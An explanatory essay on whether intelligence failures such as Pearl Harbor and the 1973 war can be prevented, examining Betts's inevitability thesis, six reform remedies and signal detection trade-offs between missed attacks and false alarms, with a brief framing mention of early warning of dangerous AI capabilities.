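# Can intelligence failures be prevented? Inevitability, institutional reform and warning of dangerous AI

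## What intelligence failure, warning and surprise mean

Intelligence services collect and analyse information so that a government can see threats coming. People speak of an intelligence failure when the services miss a threat, or see it but cannot get anyone to act. The best-known cases are the surprise attacks by Japan on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, by Egypt and Syria on Israel in October 1973, by al-Qaeda on the United States on 11 September 2001, and by Hamas on Israel on 7 October 2023. In each case, investigators later found that the victim had signs of the attack beforehand.

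Scholars disagree about how far governments can prevent intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that organisational reform cannot prevent them. This is the standard statement of the pessimistic view, known as the inevitability thesis. Reformists trace failures to causes that institutions can change, so they expect fewer failures after reform. Governments and AI developers now face a related problem, since they want to learn of dangerous capabilities in AI models before those capabilities cause harm. Much of the dispute over intelligence failure arises because writers use "failure", "warning", "surprise" and "inevitable" in several senses.

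### Intelligence failure

In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) reviewed the case studies and found no agreed definition of the term. People use it when an intelligence service does not predict an event, when leaders ignore what the service told them, and even when the weakness was in another part of government, such as aviation security before September 2001.

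An intelligence failure can be defined as a wrong or missing assessment, or a right one that did not reach or move the people who had to act, followed by harm or surprise. Gomez argues against counting right assessments that had no effect, because leaders are free to disregard an assessment and he does not see how their inaction can be a failure of intelligence. Grabo (2002), who had spent three decades as a warning analyst for the US government, took the wider view in *Anticipating Surprise*. She held that warning does not exist until the policymaker has it and knows that he has it. The wider definition suits a dispute about whether countries can escape surprise, because under the narrow one an intelligence service could eliminate its failures while its country suffered as many surprises as before.

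A policy failure is a bad decision by people who had an accurate picture of the situation and believed it. In practice, it is hard to separate from an intelligence failure. Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, concluded from the public record on 11 September that intelligence officers had told the government clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. By his account, many senior officials received and believed this warning, but the government still did not take protective measures to match. He declined to settle whether this was a success or a failure of strategic warning. By the definition above, it was a failure of strategic warning and also a policy failure. *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate* (Abdalla and Davies, 2021) quotes a saying among intelligence officers that there are "only intelligence failures and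 policy successes", and these labels do tend to come from policymakers.

Surprise can also come from bad luck. On 9 November 1989 an East German official made some ambiguous remarks about border crossings at an improvised press conference. Crowds went to the checkpoints, the guards let them through, and the Berlin Wall was open that night. Gomez uses the case to show how little sense it makes to speak of a failure to predict. The official himself did not know what his words would set off, so no service could have learned it from him. Analysts might have judged that the East German regime was weak, but they could not have known the date the Wall would open.

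A reasonable judgement can prove wrong. In September 1962 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Davis suggests they were wrong partly because they did not know how badly informed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about the seriousness of American warnings. But in the same estimate the analysts advised the government to keep watching the island, and American intelligence then found the missiles. A single wrong estimate is weak evidence of a defective service, and a critic needs an analyst's whole record to judge whether she is bad or unlucky. An analyst who is 90 per cent confident in each of a hundred judgements should get about ten of them wrong, and if she gets none wrong, her stated confidence was too low.

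### Warning, indicators and surprise attack

Warning is either tactical or strategic, depending on how specific it is. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack or event is imminent, including its time, place or form. Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, early enough to change policy or preparation. Davis adds that strategic warning relies mostly on inference and describes the danger only in general terms, because it must come well before signs of a specific incident are visible.

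The fall of Kabul in August 2021 shows that a government can have strategic warning without tactical warning. Gomez notes that the American government had heard warnings for months that the Afghan state would probably collapse soon after US troops withdrew. But nobody had signs that the president would flee on 15 August, and the speed of the collapse surprised even the Taliban.

Davis explains the value of general warning with the example of a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come. She can still install lights, good locks and an alarm that makes an intruder grab what he can and run. These precautions take money and effort, and the burglar may never come. Davis cites other scholars who argue that a prepared government with no specific warning limits damage better than a warned government that has not prepared. He therefore wants to judge warning by the damage it averts, and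 considers avoiding all surprise an unrealistic standard.

Officials tend to think of strategic and tactical warning as stages of one process. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes the sequence they expect, from high-level strategic warning down to unambiguous tactical warning, and objects that part of that sequence has repeatedly been missing.

Analysts follow a developing threat by using indicators, which are observable developments chosen in advance as signs that the threat is growing, such as an army calling up its reservists or moving ammunition to forward depots. Choosing them in advance commits analysts to a view of what would count as evidence before it arrives. Grabo maintained that the method had a good record, and that analysts who used it had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. She also recalled that a newcomer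 to the field, on hearing this, said the analysts could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

A surprise attack catches a victim unprepared because the victim did not expect the attack, its timing or its form. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, collects the definitions scholars have relied on. Ephraim Kam defines surprise as anything contrary to expectation. Uri Bar-Joseph emphasises the attacker's efforts to give the victim a false picture of the threat, so that the victim's forces are in the wrong place when the attack comes. Ariel Levite's "strategic surprise" is broader than either. It occurs when an actor suddenly realises that it has been working from a mistaken view of a threat to its vital interests, whether or not an attack follows. Barnea's own examples include the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, the Soviet collapse and even the Egyptian president's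 peace initiative of 1977.

A victim can expect an attack and still be surprised by its timing or form. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* gives the Normandy landings of 1944 as the plainest case. The Germans fully expected an invasion, but deception misled them about its details. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* distinguishes this kind of surprise, which gives the attacker an edge over an opponent who is fighting back, from surprise that aims to win the objective before there is any active opposition. According to Barnea's figures, about 200 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 400 Egyptian ones at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967.

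### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Early writers on surprise blamed a shortage of information, until Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed how much information the Americans had before the attack. They could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves correctly. They had also intercepted messages from Tokyo to Honolulu, and the congressional review after the attack faulted the intelligence offices of the War and Navy Departments for not recognising what those messages meant. But the Americans lacked the date, a list of targets and a sound estimate of how much risk Japan would accept.

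Wohlstetter called evidence that points to the coming event a signal, and everything else noise. Noise includes true reports about other matters and sensible guesses about other targets. *Roberta Wohlstetter*, a History News Network tribute to her work, lists some of what surrounded the signals in 1941. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered the Americans' guard. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

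The same evidence looks much clearer after an attack than before it. The strength of a piece of evidence is how probable it is if an attack is coming, divided by how probable it is if no attack is coming. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a raid on a certain harbour this week. She then reads an intercepted request for news of the ships there. Such a request is 90 per cent likely if a raid is planned, but 60 per cent likely even if none is, since foreign governments take a routine interest in fleets. The ratio is 1.5, so her estimate rises from 2 per cent to only about 3. After the raid, people see that the request fitted the plan, but they forget how likely it was anyway because they no longer consider the harmless explanation.

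A. R. Northridge, in a CIA article also called *Pearl Harbor*, describes a lecture given on the evening of 5 December 1941. An American professor with no access to secrets, relying on newspapers, told his audience that Japan would attack the United States, probably that weekend, and would almost certainly raid Hawaii as a diversion. That same weekend, at a colloquium on "Peace in the Pacific", a number of well-known officials, journalists and regional experts agreed that American military involvement there was unlikely. The professor's success does not show that the truth was plain to anyone who looked, because a reader on 6 December could not have known whether to believe him or the colloquium, and nobody has collected the confident lectures that turned out wrong.

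Northridge blamed stereotypes. Americans thought the Japanese incapable of doing them serious harm, although military observers in China had seen and often admired the skill of Japanese forces. A military intelligence paper of about that time discussed major fleet battles in the Pacific and a possible cruiser raid on merchant ships near Panama, but did not mention Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii. Northridge thought a professional analyst had "only a little chance" of predicting the attack. Unlike the noise in the evidence that Wohlstetter emphasized, stereotypes are a fault in the people reading it, and training might at least reduce them.

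A later study gives some support to the idea that better reasoning would have helped. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the Pearl Harbor case, updating the probability of an attack as each piece of evidence came in. On their analysis, the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread at the time. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low, but they argue that the possible damage was large enough for the figures to have been useful to commanders. They chose the case knowing how it ended. Their result shows that the evidence contained more information than officials drew from it, but leaves open whether a staff in 1941 would have picked out the fleet's silence among all the other silences and rumours they had to weigh.

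Wohlstetter's own conclusion, which Gomez quotes, was that "We have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it."

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws a paradox from Betts's work that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are in the intelligence pipeline before every significant one. Whether that should discourage reformers depends on what "inevitable" means, and it can mean at least four things.

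The claim that intelligence failure is inevitable may mean only that some failure will happen some day. This is nearly certain, and it is compatible with any amount of reform. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of a serious intelligence failure each year, and the years are independent. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one failure is 99.5 per cent, and the expected number is five. If reform halves the yearly risk, the chance of at least one failure is still 92 per cent, but the expected number falls to two and a half. A commentary in Small Wars Journal takes this position. It calls surprise inevitable because adversaries constantly probe for openings, but it also asks for better tactical warning and for policymakers who follow through on it.

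A stronger claim is that every determined surprise attack succeeds. It applies only to attempted attacks, so it does not cover attacks that an enemy called off, or revolutions and collapses that nobody planned as a surprise. Even if the claim is true, a country can still limit the damage by preparing, as Davis's householder does.

The claim that nobody can lower the rate of intelligence failure directly contradicts the reformers, who predict a lower rate after reform. One more failure after a reorganisation does not settle the dispute, because both sides expect some failures. Settling it requires a comparison of failure rates, which are hard to obtain. The political scientist Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, pointed out that an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may cancel his plans. The correct warning then looks like a false alarm, and a count of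 failures omits one of the intelligence service's best results.

Finally, "inevitable" may mean that a service can lower its rate of failure only by making more of another kind of error. If analysts warn on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. If failure is inevitable in this sense, officials can still choose which error they prefer, so some reforms are worth making, but they cannot reduce both errors at once. That would require evidence or methods that better distinguish real threats from harmless situations.

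Betts argues that the usual remedies create new problems while solving old ones, which goes beyond the first claim and comes close to the fourth. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a study of the Hamas attack, argues that the political roots of surprise have no technical or organisational fix. Gat makes the second claim about twentieth-century wars in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), though in a later reply to Barnea he denies that surprise is nearly inevitable. Barnea rejects the third claim and wants Israel to study the reforms the United States and Britain have made.

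## Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

Betts wrote *Analysis, War, and Decision* after working for the Senate committee that investigated American intelligence in the 1970s. By then, scholars had studied the intelligence failures before Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Korean War and the October War of 1973, and reformers had a familiar list of remedies. Betts accepted that some faults are "curable pathologies". But he thought many errors came from dilemmas, where guarding against one mistake exposes an intelligence service to another.

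### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Evidence about what an adversary will do is ambiguous, so analysts cannot be certain.
2. Honest analysts who work from ambiguous evidence reach ambivalent judgements, which leave leaders free to go on believing what they already believed.
3. Reforms that a government makes after a failure lose their force over time.
4. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Because analysis and decision influence each other, nobody can separate intelligence failure from policy failure.
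5. The usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.
6. Organisational reform therefore cannot prevent intelligence failures.

The ambiguity of the evidence is hard to dispute. An adversary that plans an attack tries to hide it, and Wirtz notes that analysts who receive unusually clear information must consider whether the enemy wants them to have it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist and Betts's colleague at Columbia University, described intelligence as a contest between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. A government that discovers a leak will also close it. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because a storm does not change course in response to a forecast.

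How ambiguous the evidence is depends partly on how much a service collects. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review in the CIA's journal, Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) traced the main intelligence failure before 11 September to "insufficient collection of unambiguous information". If so, more collection could have removed some of the ambiguity. Betts added that an all-out effort has drawbacks, because the service loses focus and puts its ships and aircraft at risk, as the United States did with the *Pueblo*, a spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. These drawbacks are a reason to limit collection at some point, but a service can still become more accurate, even if it can never be certain.

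Betts's footnotes on Vietnam illustrate ambivalent judgement. CIA analysts were criticising the results of American bombing in the region even before the Tonkin Gulf crisis of August 1964. But the agency occasionally issued more hopeful evaluations, where a president looking for encouragement could find it. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew one to the president's attention in June 1965.

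Simple rules for resolving such conflicts do not work reliably either. The Senate committee criticised leaders for concentrating on the latest raw reports instead of finished analyses, and thought this had contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning indicators because finished intelligence played down the possibility of war. Always trusting the finished analysis would have helped over Cyprus but done harm in the October War. These two cases are good evidence against any fixed rule, but they do not show that leaders who weigh both kinds of material must do badly.

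Betts drew on the sociologist Harold Wilensky for the claim that reforms lose their force. Wilensky argued that time helps scientists because their institutions exist to produce knowledge, but that people in most other organisations eventually go back to maintaining authority, accommodating rival departments and serving established doctrine. This is plausible, but the record is mixed. Betts noted that military promotion systems had penalised intelligence officers, and that the intelligence agencies of the separate services had corrected this by the early 1970s, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had not. Even a reform that fades after ten years is useful in the meantime, and a government can renew it. The premise therefore supports only the conclusion that reforms need upkeep, which is weaker than the one Betts wanted.

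Betts emphasized the claim about leaders most. He held that in the best-known failures, decision makers most often made the most crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally did, and the people who collect information seldom did. By 2007 he thought leaders ignored intelligence more often than they misused it.

However, a count of dismissed warnings can easily be unfair to leaders, because historians know which warnings were correct. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 96 per cent of those years, but the two exceptions were presumably the world wars. A leader who dismisses a warning of war will usually be right. Some of the dismissals that Betts blames on leaders' psychology may therefore have been reasonable judgements that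 turned out to be wrong.

Even if leaders are the main cause of failure, it may still be preventable, because reformers may have worked on the wrong people. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, by a former head of a corporate intelligence team, argues that institutions can learn to turn correct warnings into action. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the team correctly identified the likely move, its timing and the consequences for the company's staff, facilities and supply chains. This is a single success, reported by the team's own leader, and a company has only its own people and property to protect. A government that receives the same warning must also decide whether to confront Russia.

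### Six remedies and their costs

Most of the argument rests on the premise that the remedies create new problems. Betts considered six of them.

Worst-case analysis requires analysts to treat an ambiguous move as the start of the most dangerous thing the adversary could do. This protects against complacency, but a country that prepares for every possible attack spends heavily on attacks that never come. Betts also warned that repeated false alarms make people less sensitive to the next warning. In May 1973, for example, Israel's commanders thought an Egyptian attack more likely than they did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. The scholar Michael Handel told Betts that Elazar complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Elazar was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues.

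Multiple advocacy means a leader hears competing views from people who hold them. The political scientist Alexander George proposed it in 1972 to stop one faction from controlling what a president knows. He said the advocates should be roughly equal in power, influence, competence, information, analytic resources and bargaining skill. Betts replied that a government can share out resources and places in meetings, but can rarely equalise the rest by design. If it did, it would strengthen mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and a leader who is not an expert would still have to choose between experts who disagree. The leader would also have more to read. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his own work. Being heard does not guarantee influence either. In October 1964 George Ball,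 the under secretary of state, wrote a memorandum questioning the case for escalating the war in Vietnam, and the president rejected his advice.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. This can expose unquestioned assumptions, but listeners soon learn that the advocate objects to everything, and they can discount the objections as part of the job. They may even become more confident because they feel they have considered the other side. A government can instead choose people who really believe the dissenting view, but this also brings their politics into the assessment. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, called Team B, make a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The organisers had chosen people who were already more pessimistic about Soviet aims, and Betts examined the resulting controversy in his 2007 book.

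Consolidation brings separate agencies under one authority, or puts their analysts in one place, so that nobody misses connections between facts that different agencies hold. But it sacrifices competition between analysts and the duplication that allows one agency to catch another's mistake. In 2005 an American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended more centres where analysts from several agencies would work together. According to Dujmovic, Betts objected that such centres reduce competitive analysis, create new barriers to sharing information and become large bureaucracies that are hard to remove. After the 1973 war, Israel's reformers instead proposed more independent voices. Betts pointed out that most of their proposals resembled bodies the United States already had, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

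Consolidation may also change less than its supporters expect. In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the American intelligence agencies. In *Betts*, an interview with Gwertzman for the Council on Foreign Relations, Betts said it was still unclear whether the director would prevail in disputes with the Defense Department. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, complained that reorganisations can send old problems "to live in new residences".

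Incentives are meant to make analysts bolder or more careful. Some are plainly worth having, such as promotion rules that do not punish officers for choosing intelligence work. But any measure of good performance encourages analysts to protect themselves against the error it penalises. Analysts will warn too often if their service punishes missed attacks, and keep quiet if it punishes false alarms. A review of the 2007 book in The American Interest (2007) describes a similar problem. The reviewer, who had helped to run the American estimates process, remembered that analysts faced heavy penalties for appearing to tell leaders what they wanted to hear, but no comparable penalty for being irrelevant. Many therefore answered safe questions that no one had asked. Rewarding relevance instead would bring analysts closer to the political pressure that the existing incentives protected them from.

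The last remedy is training against bias, which Betts called cognitive rehabilitation. Analysts can learn that people tend to notice evidence that fits their expectations. But they also need expectations to make sense of incomplete reports, and an analyst who abandons hers whenever a strange report arrives will be wrong most of the time. General advice is of little use here, and Betts quoted Clausewitz's complaint about textbooks that tell commanders to believe only reliable intelligence and never to stop being suspicious. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* adds that intelligence services like training for the same reason they like reorganisation, because they can do it without changing anything outside the service. Training the people who write intelligence will not solve the problem if it lies with the people who receive it.

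The six remedies fail for different reasons. Worst-case analysis trades one error for another. A leader's limited time and expertise are the main obstacles to multiple advocacy. Training may do too little, but it mainly requires money and classroom time, and Betts gives less reason to think it does harm. His 1978 phrase "mixed blessings" covers remedies whose side effects range from small to large.

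### Later versions of the argument

In *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts sorted the causes of failure into three groups. The "outside enemies" are foreign adversaries. The "innocent enemies" are organisational faults such as negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills. The "inherent enemies" are limits of the human mind and conflicts within intelligence work, such as that between sharing information and keeping it secret. He thought reformers spent most of their effort on organisational faults, while the inherent limits caused much of the damage. Yet he described these limits as extraordinarily resistant but "not immune to defeat".

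This is a more moderate position than the title of the 1978 article suggests. Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) summarises Betts's practical advice as preferring incremental to radical change, because a service cannot perfect any one part of its work without damaging others. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) sums up the central idea with the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch. The American Interest calls him a fatalist but notes that he repeatedly judged particular initiatives to be "more good than bad".

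Betts also proposed that every major estimate include the views of a generalist known for unusual thinking, who would argue that the adversary might break with its past behaviour. Experts on a country are normally better at predicting what it will do, but their knowledge can mislead them when the country acts out of character. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, a joke went round the CIA that the analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong. Jervis, whom Betts quotes, observed that it is "particularly difficult for analysts to get it right when the truth is implausible". The proposal looks much like devil's advocacy, which Betts had doubted in 1978, but he wanted someone with enough standing that colleagues could not simply dismiss the objections.

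Betts also made suggestions about political pressure on intelligence. A president might choose a director from the opposition party, or Congress might create oversight bodies with independence like the Federal Reserve's. He opposed giving the director a fixed term, because a director who lacks the president's trust has little influence. Columbia University Press' *Richard Betts and Intelligence Reform* (2008) reports that many of his ideas went into a Senate bill to establish a commission on foreign intelligence. He also advised policymakers not to demand both a range of opinions and a single agreed position, and to be less ambitious abroad where they understood less.

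Jervis shared this pessimism about hidden plans but spent his career trying to improve analysis. In the late 1970s he examined for the CIA why it had not foreseen the fall of the Shah of Iran, and he later served with Betts on a four-person review of the intelligence failure before the Iraq war. The introduction to *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), a collection in Jervis's honour, says that he exposed the agencies' faults so that analysts would at least know about them. He thought that analysts could learn to reason better, but that sound reasoning would still sometimes lead them to the wrong answer.

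Ephraim Kam, who approached the problem from the psychology of the victim, concluded in the last chapter of *Surprise Attack* (1988) that safeguards usually fail. He considered war harder to predict than other matters on which intelligence services make estimates, because analysts' biases, obstacles within organisations and political constraints on leaders all affect one another. A safeguard normally deals with only one of these. This justifies pessimism if any one of them is enough to produce a surprise, since removing one leaves the others in place. But if a surprise requires several of them at once, removing one may prevent it.

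In his 2024 reassessment, Wirtz agrees with Betts that failure is inevitable but emphasises that governments can make it less likely if they treat warning and response as one problem. A warning has an effect only if it arrives in time and the leaders who receive it realise that they are responsible for acting. Wirtz regards leaders' receptivity to warning as the main difference between success and failure.

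In *The Key to Intelligence Success*, Wirtz explains that leaders hesitate because they are likely to receive only a general assessment that an adversary's forces are moving from routine readiness to a higher state of alert. Some wait for something definite, and by then it is generally too late. He therefore recommends modest and fairly inexpensive responses, such as changing alert levels, adding reconnaissance or taking diplomatic steps. Leaders do not need to be as sure of a warning to respond in these ways. This amounts to a reform, and it does not require analysts to become more accurate.

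### Whether a cost cancels the benefit

Every remedy has drawbacks, but some may still be worth adopting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country would suffer ten serious intelligence failures in a century, six of them because its agencies did not share what they knew. Merging the agencies prevents four of those six but causes one new failure, because analysts in the merged agency challenge each other less. The country then has seven failures instead of ten.

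To show that reform achieves little, Betts would need evidence that the new problems are about as bad as the old ones. An essay in E-International Relations compares the history of reform to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new weakness appears each time someone deals with an old one. The comparison holds only if each new weakness is as serious as the last, which is the point in dispute. Betts himself writes that what can be improved easily "helps marginally", while changes that would help more are hard to make. A Hoover Institution article written six years after 11 September similarly concluded that some good reforms had gone through, but that none was likely to make American intelligence dramatically better.

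Both judgements are informed, but neither rests on a measured rate of failure. In his essay for *The Future of Intelligence*, Betts acknowledged that the agencies had done "a huge amount" since the Cold War to train analysts and make them aware of their biases. He asked whether this had made a detectable difference to their success, and wrote that he had "no idea" how one would try to measure it. This admission weakens his own case as well as the reformers', because nobody can know that the effect of training is marginal without a way to measure it.

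Case studies cannot easily fill the gap. The American Interest reports that Betts criticizes official inquiries for tending to assume that if analysts did one thing and failed, doing the opposite would have worked and will work next time. The inquiries also study only a handful of incidents. The same caution applies to the inevitability thesis, because the cases behind it are mostly failures too. A historian who studies only surprises will find ambiguous evidence and distracted leaders in all of them. To know how much these factors matter, she would also have to look for them in cases where the warning worked.

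Even a marginal improvement can be valuable when the harm is large. If a reform prevented one in twenty attacks on the scale of 11 September, most people would probably think it worth its cost, even though they would still call the intelligence service unreliable.

Some failures also persist because nobody has tried to fix them. Wirtz told Defense Media Network that a dozen panels and congressional reports in the decade before 11 September had identified a gap between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement, and that policymakers were not motivated to close it. This supports Betts's view that many failures have political causes, but it is poor evidence that closing the gap would not have worked.

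### Why some services do better than others

The inherent enemies Betts emphasises, such as ambiguous evidence, overworked leaders and the limits of the human mind, are present in almost every intelligence service. They explain well why no service has a perfect record, but they cannot explain why one service warns successfully and another does not, or why the same service sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Wirtz similarly argues that if accurate signals are always somewhere in the system, they cannot account for the difference between success and failure.

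The US Navy was surprised at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and ambushed the Japanese fleet at Midway six months later, though its analysts had the same cognitive limits both times. Wirtz credits good intelligence at Midway, but also a capable staff and a commander who knew that he was responsible for acting and used the warning well. The country was also at war by June 1942, so its commanders already expected Japanese attacks and could move ships to meet one without the political trouble this would have caused in peacetime.

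Betts's theory does include a factor that varies, since leaders differ in temperament and judgement. By one historian's count, Stalin had 84 warnings available to him before the German invasion of 1941. He suspected that provocateurs were behind them, and officials who brought him such reports risked being shot. Few leaders are as hard to warn as Stalin was. But if leaders' receptivity explains why outcomes differ, reformers can ask how institutions affect it. They can change who briefs a leader, whether an analyst may go over a superior's head and what a leader gives up by responding cautiously.

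Wirtz's explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to call a leader unreceptive after a disaster and open after a success. To test it, researchers would have to judge how receptive leaders were before knowing what happened, and also count the times when receptive leaders responded to threats that were not real.

An episode in Wirtz's account includes both a dilemma and a curable fault. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence had secret taps on the Egyptian telephone network. Its director, Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority, and he did not want to risk revealing the taps by switching them on. That was a true dilemma, since using a secret source can destroy it. But Zeira then told Israeli officials that the system had detected nothing, when he had never activated it. That fault was not inherent in intelligence work, and a rule that a second officer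 must confirm the status of important sources would have addressed it with little extra work.

### What Betts means by "inevitable"

Betts clearly argues that some failure will happen some day. "The best of intelligence systems will have big failures," he wrote in 2007, and his first four premises are enough to support this. He does not claim that every determined surprise attack succeeds. In 1980 he observed that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, which he found surprising, but "most" allows for exceptions.

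Betts accepts that marginal gains are possible, and he proposed reforms himself. He does not claim that the rate of failure cannot be lowered, so readers who cite his 1978 article as proof that reform is pointless overstate his thesis.

Betts comes closer to claiming that a service can reduce one kind of error only by making more of another. That claim describes worst-case analysis well, but taken strictly it would rule out any reform that improves a service's judgement overall, and Betts allows for some of these. For example, an unconventional generalist might notice a real threat that the experts had dismissed, without treating every harmless event as a threat. Betts thinks that some failures will always occur and that most reforms have side effects that cancel part of their benefit. He does not claim to have measured how large that part is, which is an empirical question.

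## The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

Betts's objections to worst-case analysis and to incentives describe a problem that every detector has. A radar operator in the Second World War who reported every faint trace missed few aircraft but raised many false alarms, while one who waited for a clear trace raised few false alarms but missed many aircraft. Signal detection theory grew out of military work on this problem, and researchers later applied it to medical diagnosis and lie detection. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposed that intelligence services use the theory to measure how well they warn.

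The theory reduces warning to whether there is a real threat and whether the system sounds an alarm. A miss is a real threat that sets off no alarm, and a false alarm is one set off by a harmless situation. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that do.

An intelligence service must decide how strong the evidence of a threat has to be before it raises an alarm. Lowering this alarm threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The service can reduce both kinds of error only by improving discriminability, which is how well the evidence separates real threats from harmless situations, regardless of the threshold.

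### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy is preparing an attack in one week out of every 500, or about once in ten years. The warning system catches 90 per cent of these preparations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other weeks. Over 500 weeks, it gives an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 25 false ones, so only about 3.5 per cent of its alarms are true.

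This system is probably better than any real one. McClelland describes a drug test with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. He considers this extraordinary performance and notes that doctors diagnosing appendicitis do much worse. Yet if 2 per cent of a company's employees use drugs, only 28 per cent of those who test positive are users. When an event is rare, most alarms are false because the detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one.

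The service might decide that 25 false alarms are too many, and raise the threshold until only 1 per cent of harmless weeks set off an alarm. To work out how many attacks it would then miss, one needs a model of how the evidence varies. In the equal-variance normal model, the strength of the evidence in harmless weeks follows a bell curve. In weeks when an attack is coming it follows a second bell curve of the same width, with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures discriminability and has the symbol d′:

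d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.64 for 5 per cent, so d′ is about 2.93. Moving the threshold does not change d′. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, z is −2.33, so z for the hit rate must be 0.60, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 73 per cent.

To keep the hit rate at 90 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the service would need a d′ of about 3.61, which would require better evidence or better ways of interpreting it.

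| System | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms for each true one | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90% | 5% | 28 | 3.5% |
| Higher threshold, same evidence | 73% | 1% | 7 | 13% |
| Better evidence | 90% | 1% | 5.5 | 15% |

Most alarms would still be false. To catch 90 per cent of attacks and have half its alarms be true, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 550 harmless weeks. If the service raised the threshold until half its alarms were true, without improving the system in any other way, it would catch only about 41 per cent of attacks. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that the quest for certainty can have dire consequences. In this example, leaders who insist on alarms that are at least as likely to be true as false will miss most attacks.

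The percentages depend on the two bell curves and on the assumed frequency of attacks, and nobody knows either for real surprise attacks. An enemy that hides its preparations brings the curves closer together. But under any plausible assumptions, a service that moves its threshold to miss fewer attacks will raise more false alarms.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Suppose an alert costs C whether or not the enemy attacks, and averts a loss of L if the enemy does. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected benefit of the alert is p × L. A leader should therefore order it when

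p × L > C, or equivalently L > C ÷ p.

At a probability of 3.5 per cent, an alert is worthwhile if the loss it would avert is more than about 29 times its cost. A $10 million alert would have to avert more than about $290 million of damage, which it could easily do if the target were a fleet in harbour.

L is smaller than the total damage from an attack, because forces on alert also suffer losses. C includes both money and the risk that the enemy will mistake an alert for preparations to attack. Gat reports that because of this risk, Israel held back its tanks on the Egyptian front on the day of the 1973 attack until it was too late.

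Leaders can use the figure of 29 to decide whether to respond to these alarms or ignore them all, but not to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Compared with the higher threshold, the lower one produces about 20 extra false alarms in 500 weeks and catches only 0.17 extra attacks. To justify the extra false alarms, the loss averted by catching an attack must be about 116 times the loss from each false alarm. If it is 60 times, leaders should respond to the alarms they get, but the service would do better with the higher threshold.

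An analyst can also wait for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell include this choice in their model of warning, along with the time leaders need to respond. Waiting may raise p, but it usually lowers L, because a late alert averts less damage.

### The May alert and the two parrots

A false alarm can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Betts recounted that this happened to Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, after the alert of May 1973.

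One false alarm probably should not have hurt Elazar so much. Suppose that 15 per cent of a good judge's alarms are true and 3.5 per cent of a poor judge's, as with the best and worst systems in the table. Then 85 per cent of the good judge's alarms are false, compared with 96.5 per cent of the poor judge's. Colleagues who had thought Elazar equally likely to be either should have lowered their confidence that he was the good judge from 50 per cent to about 47. If he had said he was nearly certain of war, the error would have counted against him much more. An officer who gives a probability with his alarm therefore protects his credibility, because everyone can see that he expected to be wrong fairly often.

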